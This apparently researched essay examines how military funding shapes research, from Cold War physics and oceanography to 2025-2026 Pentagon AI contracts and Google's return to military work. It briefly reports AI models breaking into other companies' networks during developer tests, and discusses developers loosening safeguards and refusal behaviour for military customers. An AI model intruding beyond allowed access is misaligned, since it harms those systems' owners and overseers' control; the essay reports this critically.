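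The restrictions changed several times during the year. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images, including the archive from the blackout. In October, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* (2026), a notice from a satellite image reseller, told customers that the closed areas had shrunk significantly. But in November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarized a New York Times report that restrictions covered much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces were officially stationed. Planet may have reimposed its limits, or it may never have lifted them everywhere.

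Planet is the more worrying example for a company that starts out civilian. The military did not pay for Planet's original satellites the way the NGA paid for GeoEye-1, and Planet's customers include news organizations, insurers and commodity traders. Defense and intelligence work is now the fastest-growing part of its business, up more than 50 percent in a year. The government was able to influence who could see Planet's images without helping to design its product.

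Congress may make such requests binding on companies with US government contracts. A bill the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved in July would enforce restrictions on sensitive images from these companies. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* argues that this would effectively end the companies' power to decide for themselves, though the same bill could bring them more government work. The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's space office, pointed out that China could supply pictures of the same places.

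## What historians and economists have found about military research money

The history of a single company rarely shows what it would have done without its military customer. The Air Force came close to creating a fair test when it stopped paying Northrop Grumman and Blue Origin before their rockets were finished. Historians and economists have looked for similar tests across entire sciences, entire industries and thousands of small firms. Historians mostly ask what researchers chose to study, while economists measure what companies spent, patented and sold. None of these studies focused on a company with billions of dollars in civilian revenue, so applying their findings to Google or OpenAI takes some care.

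### The dispute over American physics

The historian Paul Forman's 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics" compiled figures on American physics, including papers, physical society membership and, above all, funding. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, reviewed the figures in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Funding for basic physics research, which is not aimed at a particular device, grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense agencies provided 96 percent of it in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had existed since 1950. These figures count the nominally civilian Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency because it was responsible for nuclear weapons.

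Forman argued that this money changed physics itself. *Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel, 2008) summarizes his argument that military funding and secrecy deeply affected research on lasers, solids and quantum electronics, while the physicists went on believing that their work was pure science. Forman thought they had largely given up trying to understand nature and turned to technical feats and gadgets. Stuart Leslie made a similar argument in 1993 about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, where he thought military sponsors had steered scientists away from more fruitful subjects.

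Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, disagreed, arguing that physicists kept control of their intellectual program throughout the Cold War. Some of what they did with the money supports him. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the large particle accelerators, and physicists used them to discover many new particles, work that is hard to describe as developing military devices.

Forman's critics also have a logical point, because anyone who says that military money distorted postwar American physics needs some idea of what the field would have looked like without it, and no record of that exists. The field would certainly have been much smaller, but it is much harder to know whether physicists would have asked different questions.

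Roger Geiger, a historian of universities, suggested a way to resolve the dispute. He thought that the military and the scientists mostly wanted the same things until the funding crisis of the late 1960s, so the military didn't have to pull scientists away from basic research. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer Forman. Students who trained in laboratories full of military equipment may have learned to find military problems interesting, in which case the money partly caused the agreement.

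Plasma physics, the study of electrically charged gases, allows a rough test of Forman's argument because funding from its main source rose and fell. In the 1950s most of the field grew up around a government nuclear fusion power program that was secret from 1951 to 1958. Scientists in the program still made basic discoveries. A Princeton group worked out a general way to tell whether a plasma would be stable, presented it at secret meetings in 1955 and published it in 1958. Fusion research struggled through the 1960s and boomed again in the 1970s. Weisel compared the two decades and found that when fusion money was plentiful, it weakened other work on plasmas, such as research on space and industrial uses. The comparison supports a mild version of Forman's argument, but the program's main goal was civilian power, so it shows how a dominant funder with a practical aim can affect a field,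 whether or not that funder is military.

Later historians have been more cautious about large claims. In *Introduction*, an overview of research on Cold War science, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) warn that the source of funding did not determine what researchers found. They cite a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

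No AI developer depends on the military as much as physics did in 1954. If dominant funders redirect a field, investors and commercial customers are the most likely to have redirected AI research. Forman's argument applies better to a single team inside a company. A group that builds models only for government users may get all its money and research problems from the Pentagon, even if the company as a whole gets very little from it.

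### The Navy and the ocean

Naomi Oreskes asked the same question about American oceanography in her history *Science on a Mission* (2021). She studied Scripps, Woods Hole and Lamont, three institutions that received large sums from the US Navy during the Cold War. The Navy wanted to find enemy submarines and hide its own. Submarines are easiest to find by sound, and the path of sound through water depends on temperature and salinity. The Navy therefore paid oceanographers to measure both below the surface, repeatedly, because conditions change with the hour and the season.

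Military funding produced a great deal of good science. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, describe how the Navy's interest in the thermocline, the layer where temperature changes quickly with depth, led to an important theory of how deep water circulates. The Navy also paid for Alvin, a submarine for rescue and recovery work. The Navy used it to search for a hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the Mediterranean in 1966, and recovered the bomb. Scientists later used Alvin to explore the volcanic ridges of the deep sea.

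Oreskes also investigated what oceanographers did not study. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin to look for giant squid, but the Navy turned him down. News that a Japanese team had observed one in its natural surroundings came only in 2005. The refusal is weak evidence that military funding distorted research, because every funder refuses most of what scientists propose. Oreskes has better evidence on climate change. Jouvenet (2022), in *L’océan sous surveillance*, reports that she found from the archives that oceanographers could have made it a central subject at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Some wanted to, but nothing came of it because the Navy had other priorities. Marine biology suffered too, including research into whether the Navy's own technology harmed sea life.

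In the 1950s and 1960s the Navy classified detailed measurements of seafloor depth. Most geologists could not see them, although they were better placed than oceanographers to interpret them. Oreskes argues that this secrecy delayed the theory of plate tectonics, which explains how the continents move. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing blurred maps that showed the general shape of the seabed without exact depths.

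It is unclear from the archives how far the Navy directed individual scientists. Oreskes quotes a 1959 letter in which Paul Fye, the director of Woods Hole, wrote that reliance on military projects had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself". But Fye was writing to the National Science Foundation, whose money he wanted, so he had a reason to complain about the Navy. Navy research managers also sometimes chose projects on scientific merit and made up the military justification themselves. Jouvenet finds the detail convincing but wonders whether three institutions can support such broad conclusions.

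The scientists' own accounts are a poor guide to how military money affected their research. Oreskes thinks many oceanographers worked for the Navy and later described that work as pure science. This is the opposite of the popular story that they "painted their projects blue", pretending their research had naval uses to get money. Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude that a dominant funder can change what scientists say about their motives, even when they are sincere. An AI company's statement that military customers have not affected its research is therefore weak evidence, even if its managers believe it.

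Oceanographers had few other sources of money on that scale, whereas AI developers have many. The seafloor data is a closer parallel, because most outside researchers cannot see how models behave on classified networks either.

### Air Force competitions with and without a specification

Companies that seek military money differ from those that don't, so economists get a better comparison by studying only firms that applied for it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) compares applicants to the Air Force's part of a federal research program for small businesses.

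The Air Force traditionally told applicants exactly what it wanted. In one competition, it asked for a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began to hold "open" competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The older "conventional" competitions continued, and officials judged both kinds the same way.

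The economists concentrated on firms near the funding cutoff. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the budget determines how far down the ranking the money goes. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are usually much alike apart from the award, so if they later perform differently, the award is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

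Evaluators would have found it difficult to lift a favored applicant above the winning cutoff, which would have undermined the method. They did not know one another's scores in advance, and for 81 percent of applicants, at least one part of the score was at odds with the result. For example, a losing firm might have scored higher than one of the winners on the quality of its team.

The economists put both kinds of competition into one model. Leaving out the adjustments for rank, score and the particular competition, it is:

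Y = a + b × Award + c × (Award × Open)

Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later winning another military contract by 11.4 percentage points, compared with losing one. Winning a conventional competition lowered that chance by an estimated 8.6 points, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two effects was 20 points.

The main results cover 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The economists followed them until January 2023.

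| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No clear effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Possibly negative |
| At least one highly original patent | +7 points | No clear effect |
| Further awards from the program | No clear effect | Probably positive |

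A gain of 11.4 percentage points is large, since about 17 percent of all the firms won a military contract outside the program. A patent counted as highly original if it drew on earlier patents from an unusually wide range of fields.

Award size cannot explain the difference, because open awards were smaller. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in a conventional competition. It required only a report on how the Air Force might use the firm's technology. Howell and colleagues think the work helped firms prove to the military that their products were useful, and gave them evidence to show investors that they had a large potential customer.

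Firms that entered open competitions were also more likely to have venture capital already and to be near San Francisco, Boston or New York. To check whether such differences explained the results, the economists adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, which made little difference. Among 507 firms that had first applied to a conventional competition and then to an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. The economists also compared conventional competitions with each other, using how much the proposals differed to judge how vague each competition was. Winning a vaguer one had a better effect on patents than winning a narrower one.

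The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In a 2023 draft with a larger sample, Howell and colleagues estimated the gain in venture capital at 6 points, half the later figure. One of the four economists worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in its reform succeeding, though the method leaves little room for favoritism. The later military contracts may also have been for something other than the technology in the original proposal.

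Conventional winners tended to come back for more awards. The Pentagon worries about "SBIR mills", firms that live on the SBIR program's small research awards without selling much to civilians or the military. In 2019, about a quarter of the Pentagon's SBIR winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy, which sets broader topics. Like Thinking Machines, but on a smaller scale, repeat winners can survive for years by pleasing one funder.

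For AI developers, the study suggests that the wording of a military request may matter more than the amount of money. The Pentagon's broad request for AI agents in 2025 was closer to an open competition, while a list of military tests that a model must pass is closer to a request with narrow specifications.

But open awards helped these firms in a way that hardly applies to a frontier developer. Half of the firms had five employees or fewer, and an Air Force award could help one find its first investors. OpenAI does not need a $50,000 award, or even the $2 million that the Pentagon committed in 2025, to convince investors that its products are useful. The program also had no classified projects, so the study cannot show how secrecy affects research. The study measured how much firms invented and sold, but included little about whether they changed the subject of their research. Anduril won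 its first government contract in an open competition in 2019 and at least $756 million more in military contracts by the end of 2023. That is a success by the study's measure, but Anduril makes military technology and did not need to shift towards defense.

### Future orders and private research spending

A small contract can have a large effect if the company expects a bigger one to follow. Howell and colleagues explain their results partly with a 2021 study by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca. It found that companies that won government research contracts spent more of their own money on research, because they could hope to sell the results to the government later without competing for the order.

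Texas Instruments responded to the same incentive in the 1950s, and AI developers now have it through prototype agreements. But to change a developer's plans, the expected orders would have to be large compared with what it could earn from civilian customers. A $1 billion production contract would transform a small defense firm but might not change the plans of a company that earns many times as much from subscriptions and advertising.

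Economists have also asked whether military research money adds to private research or replaces it. A company might use a government contract to pay for work it would have done anyway. Government projects can also hire away scientists and push up their pay, leaving fewer for private laboratories. Economists call both effects "crowding out". The opposite, "crowding in", happens when public money leads companies to spend more of their own money on research, perhaps because it pays for laboratories and knowledge they can use in other projects.

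In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested whether military research funding leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research, using data on industries in many wealthy countries and on individual French firms. Governments might give money to industries that are already growing, so they used changes in military research budgets, which often depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's commercial prospects. They estimated how much each industry could expect to receive from a change in its country's military research spending, then looked at how much its companies spent themselves.

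Economists found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, private research spending rose by roughly 5 percent, an effect called crowding in. Companies also employed more researchers, so the extra spending did not go only to higher pay for the same people.

That average is a poor guide to how a single AI company would respond. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year of its own money on research and gets $2 million from the Pentagon. Taken literally, the estimate implies that another $200,000 from the Pentagon would lead the company to spend an extra $500 million, which is absurd. The estimate comes from industries where government money was a substantial part of the total. Crowding out could also be a bigger problem in AI than in most industries, because few people can train frontier models and a company cannot quickly hire more. If it moves ten of them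 to a military project, some civilian or safety project probably loses them, whatever happens to total spending.

The finding also leaves Forman's question open. Private research could rise by 5 percent because companies pursue more of their own ideas or because they put their own money into whatever the military wants next, and total spending would be the same in either case.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

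Daniel Gross has studied what happens when the government stops inventors from publishing. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An inventor under an order could not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad, and the office would not grant an American patent until it lifted the order. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

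This let Gross compare inventions that had stayed public with similar ones that the government had hidden for a few years and then released. The orders kept technology secret, but other inventors built less on the hidden inventions. Inventors could not choose whether to receive an order, so the comparison avoids some of the difficulty of studying companies that volunteer for secret work. However, officials picked the inventions they thought most useful in war, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways.

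The secrecy around the Data Encryption Standard did similar harm, because outside designers kept making ciphers that IBM already knew how to attack. The same could happen in AI if a developer discovered a way past a model's safeguards during classified work and could not warn its competitors.

Wartime inventors who applied for patents were normally willing to publish in return for legal protection, but AI developers already keep many of their training methods secret from competitors. A government secrecy order would therefore sometimes hide only what the company would have hidden anyway. It would matter most for what developers normally publish, such as safety test results and descriptions of a model's weaknesses.

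## The Pentagon's terms for AI developers since 2025

The Air Force competitions suggest that the wording of a military request matters, and some of the wording the Pentagon has used with frontier AI developers is now public. In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers it obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo is also public, except for a classified annex.

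### The 2025 prototype agreements

OpenAI got its agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI got theirs in July. Each was for prototypes and was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon originally expected OpenAI to finish by July 2026, but HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* shows an extension to June 2027.

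Google's agreement began with $1,999,998, the same amount as OpenAI's, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), a copy of the award notice. The Pentagon probably gave both companies a standard amount instead of pricing particular research.

The companies mostly offered products they already had or were about to sell to other agencies. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that Google offered its AI chips, software for coordinating AI agents, and a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection. Anthropic offered its Claude Gov models, and OpenAI put its best models into a secure package called OpenAI for Government. xAI launched Grok for Government, which any federal agency could buy.

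When CDAO announced the awards, it said they would help the developers understand national security needs and give the military more experience with AI. Developers can learn about those needs under an agreement that pays for little research.

### What the companies agreed to share

All four agreements contain an information-sharing clause. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models and advise it on its AI strategy. They also brief officials on how the models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon may show the developers its own plans for adopting AI, in addition to the military test datasets and briefings it provides. Some of these briefings are classified.

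Officials get an early view of products they may want to buy or need to worry about, and the developers learn what a very large customer will want in a year or two.

According to The Intercept, the Pentagon hoped these exchanges would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In this kind of refinement, military users usually try a model on a task, someone records where it fails, and the company's engineers make changes and send it back for another trial. The engineers can fix many failures without changing the model itself, by giving it better instructions or connecting it to the right database. They can also change the model by training it further on military examples. The contract wording covers both approaches, so it shows that the Pentagon wanted models to improve at military tasks but not how deeply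 the companies would alter them.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they have set. She pointed out that both companies talk of red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". She may be right about where the companies are heading, but that phrase could mean an armed drone or a program that sorts supply requests without supervision.

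The companies also agreed to train military staff and to join tabletop exercises, in which their engineers and policy experts work through an imagined situation with Pentagon officials. More unusually, they agreed to "risk forecasting", or predicting the dangers of their own future products. The Pentagon reasoned that frontier developers know what is coming next and can help it avoid a strategic surprise.

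Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks sellers should not be the ones to describe the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that AI developers have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. (A military that fears losing an arms race will presumably buy more AI.) She wants the public to rely on independent assessments instead.

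Khlaaf's objection is strongest for facts that might deter a customer, such as how often a model makes mistakes on a real military task. It is weaker for models that do not exist yet, because hardly anyone outside the company knows much about them. She also cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. These disclosures are a good reason to doubt the developers' control over their products, but they also show that developers sometimes report embarrassing failures. The Pentagon could reasonably ask for the forecasts and pay someone else to check them.

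In 2025, according to DefenseScoop, Khlaaf had argued that the four companies' commercial models would probably not meet the military's usual standards for critical systems. Research projects can sometimes skip formal testing, but she thought this one needed it.

Officials blacked out much of the rest of the papers. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to the list of what it was buying and redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, it redacted a whole section called "System Oversight" and the text under a heading about testing and refining models, where the disputed draft had asked for "minimal refusal rates". These passages are the most likely to show whether the Pentagon asked for changes to the models. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers for Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence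 that none exists, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

### Hegseth's January 2026 memo

The 2025 agreements were broad and gave the companies wide room to propose what they would build. Six months later, in a Department of War memo dated January 9, 2026, Hegseth set conditions for future AI suppliers. He predicted that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade and wrote that "speed wins". He also wrote that private companies were driving the progress and that the military could not keep using models that were months or years old, so he wanted new models within 30 days of their public release.

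This rule mainly affects the work after a model's training. Within a month, the company and the Pentagon have to get the model through security approval, install it on military networks and test any changes made for military users. This is hardest for a developer with a separate military model, which must adapt and test a second model each time. So the rule gives developers a reason to keep their military models close to their civilian ones.

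Hegseth's other conditions may make the two versions differ more. He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, officials wanted these terms because they thought it unworkable to argue with a company about individual uses, before or after an operation, and believed that such decisions belonged to the military rather than to Silicon Valley executives.

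That position is reasonable for most equipment. The maker of a truck does not decide where the Army drives it. The position is less convincing for AI models because, as someone familiar with the negotiations told Axios, the developers do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations. A developer that forbids customers to select targets with its model may object on moral grounds, but it may also think the model is too unreliable for the job, and the legality of the use does not make the model more reliable.

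Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to write the "model objectivity" benchmarks. He complained of ideological "tuning" that stops models from giving truthful answers, and linked it to diversity programs, which he said had no place in the department. He did not define objectivity, which gives whoever writes the benchmarks a lot of influence, since developers will train their models to do well on them. A test made of factual questions, such as the range of a missile, would reward accuracy, but a test made of political questions that have no right answer could reward agreement with the officials who wrote it.

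Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant "alignment" as AI researchers use it, for how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. He may also have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, since the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the organization learns. Either way, he was telling officials to accept more risk in return for speed. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted fewer obstacles.

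Whether this is a good trade depends on what the model is used for. Hegseth's memo launched seven projects, one of which gives AI models to the whole department for everyday use. For office work, an outdated chatbot is a real drawback, and a wrong answer usually does little harm. Another project develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. A mistake there could kill the wrong people, so a slightly older model with well-known faults might be the better choice, but Hegseth set the same 30-day target for both kinds of work.

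### How much the developers depend on the Pentagon

A company that earns little from the Pentagon can more easily refuse its terms. A $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

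| Company | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion (annualized, November 2026) | 0.20% |
| Anthropic | $81 billion (annualized, October 2026) | 0.12% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |

Annualized revenue is a projection from recent sales, so it can differ a lot from a company's revenue over a full year. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected earlier figures of about $70 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Four such quarters would total $67 billion, and the Pentagon's maximum would be 0.15 percent of that. If the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling in a single year, the shares in the table would double but still be very small.

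The known payments are even smaller. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists a separate one-year agreement from October 2025, under which US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training". Adding the roughly $2 million from the prototype agreement, spread over two years, brings the total to about $4.5 million a year, or less than 0.01 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Classified work may pay more, and these two records may not cover everything the military buys from the company.

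Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter, or about $147 million a day. A year of Pentagon income at the maximum rate would cover about 16 hours of that loss.

OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller when they signed in 2025, so the ceiling was larger relative to their size. But Anthropic refused the later terms, lost the Pentagon's business, and still reached the revenue in the table. Payments under the 2025 agreements are therefore unlikely to explain why the other three developers stayed. They may have hoped for much larger orders or worried about what the government could do to a company that refused. Some may also have had no objection to the terms.

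### xAI

The last explanation fits xAI best. In early 2026, while OpenAI and Google were still negotiating over classified work, a senior official told Axios that one developer had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. Another source identified it as xAI, which did not comment. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety, a complaint much like Hegseth's about ideological tuning, so the Pentagon probably did not have to change his mind.

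xAI won its July 2025 award even though its chatbot, Grok, was already under scrutiny for racist and antisemitic comments that followed an update (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In one case, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI also sought work closer to weapons than its rivals did. Axios describes it as the only frontier developer to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited bid by OpenAI. OpenAI offered to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, but not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Few of a chatbot's ordinary customers need it to fly a drone, so if xAI put researchers on this problem, it would be good evidence that a military customer had changed the direction of its work. A bid shows only that the company was willing.

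The sums for OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor guide to xAI's dependence because xAI is now part of SpaceX. The military launches that SpaceX won in April 2025 are worth $5.9 billion, almost 30 times the ceiling on xAI's agreement. If xAI quarreled with the Pentagon over Grok, SpaceX would have far more to lose than the AI contract. But the Pentagon would find it hard to punish SpaceX because it needs the company's rockets. When President Trump fell out with Musk in the summer of 2025, he threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, but xAI still got its award.

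### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would put technology from eight companies on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the seven named that morning (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) and Oracle, which the Pentagon added a few hours later. Anthropic was not among them because it had refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

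The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose of the agreements as "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Currier, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that, according to the Pentagon, the companies had agreed to "any lawful use". If so, these agreements included the Pentagon's new term two months before Hegseth's deadline. Most of the wording is still secret, and OpenAI says its agreement contains some limits.

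The Pentagon also said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Hegseth's memo had already told program managers to require systems whose parts the military could replace. This is sensible purchasing, but a developer that now objects to a use on safety grounds has less bargaining power, because the military can turn to a competitor's model. In early 2026, by contrast, Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

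The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026) criticizes the Pentagon for not telling Congress and the public how it uses these models, which suggests that Congress knows little about that use.

Most military staff are more likely to use the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform. ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026, almost nine months after the launch (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a supplier takes longer than updating a model, but the delay suggests that the 30-day target will be hard to meet. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all approved for sensitive unclassified data. Grok's supplier on the platform is "Starshield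 AI", a name that matches SpaceX's government satellite business.

By May the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users, who had sent tens of millions of prompts in five months. Even 90 million prompts would average only about 14 per user per month. Many users were therefore probably trying the platform out rather than relying on it.

Axios reported in early 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, but it did not specify which safeguards. The companies may only have waived some of their usage rules, which would leave the models unchanged. If they also trained the models to refuse less, the military directly affected their safety work. Outsiders cannot log in to GenAI.mil to compare the military versions of the models with the civilian ones.

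## Google from Project Maven to classified networks

Google supplied the first model on GenAI.mil, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks too. Eight years earlier it had given up Project Maven, a much smaller military contract, because its employees objected. No other frontier developer has dropped military AI work after a staff protest and later resumed it.

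### The drone contract

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. It began with video from drones, which recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google joined late that year. It trained software on images in which people had marked vehicles, buildings and other objects, and the software could then pick out similar objects in new footage. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) cites an internal timeline that lists three tasks: detection (finding an object), classification (identifying it) and limited tracking (following it as it moves).

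Google was still developing the software in October 2017, when a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would test it. At least 50 people were working on the project. According to the timeline, they were also considering "more challenging use-cases" to meet the customer's concerns. A military customer was choosing the research problems for this team, at least.

Google seems to have wanted Project Maven mainly for the business that might follow. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. But Aileen Black of the defense sales team had written in September 2017 that Google would get $15 million over 18 months, and that she expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. Black also tied Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion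 over ten years. The Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which Black called "priceless".

Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and neither side could announce the deal without the other's consent. The press found out in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to drop the project, according to SiliconANGLE (2018), and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would not seek another contract when this one ended in March 2019. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's account of the meeting, in which Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Companies seldom explain a decision so plainly, and there is little reason to look for another cause.

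### What the AI Principles allowed

A few days later Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

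These rules might not have barred Maven itself. Google had called the project "nonoffensive" because its software would not fly drones or fire weapons, and it could have argued that the main purpose was to sort pictures. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said that another company would take over Google's AI work on Maven and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier.

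The protest changed what Google's engineers worked on, but the Pentagon still got its software from other companies. Anduril had a Maven contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft and Amazon received related contracts worth about $30 million and $20 million. Palantir became the main industry partner, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

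In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for JEDI. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The missing certifications alone would probably have been enough reason to withdraw.

### The way back

Google continued to sell to governments. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share the cloud contract that replaced JEDI, worth up to $9 billion. The 2018 exclusions were still in force, but Google could say that renting out computers and general software was not designing AI for weapons.

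On February 4, 2025, Google removed the exclusions. It explained in *Responsible AI*, a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. Google replaced the fixed exclusions with a promise to stay consistent with international law and to judge whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed the risks.

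The new rules are a much weaker commitment than the old ones. An employee who objects to a weapons project can no longer say that Google promised not to do such work, and instead has to argue about the size of the benefits, often without seeing the contract.

### The classified agreement

Google signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon five months later. In April 2026 it amended its existing contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as Tom's Hardware reports. The wording first came from one anonymous source in The Information, but a source also confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)

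The agreement states that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. But experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also concluded that the agreement requires Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He found no such duty in the parts of OpenAI's contract that OpenAI had published, but warned that other parts might undermine its assurances.

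This duty to change safeguards is the clearest sign in Google's case that a defense contract affected safety work. Many safeguards are filters, separate programs that check a user's request or the model's answer. Engineers can loosen them for one customer without retraining the model, so the civilian version of Gemini could stay unchanged. It is not public whether the Pentagon has asked for any changes.

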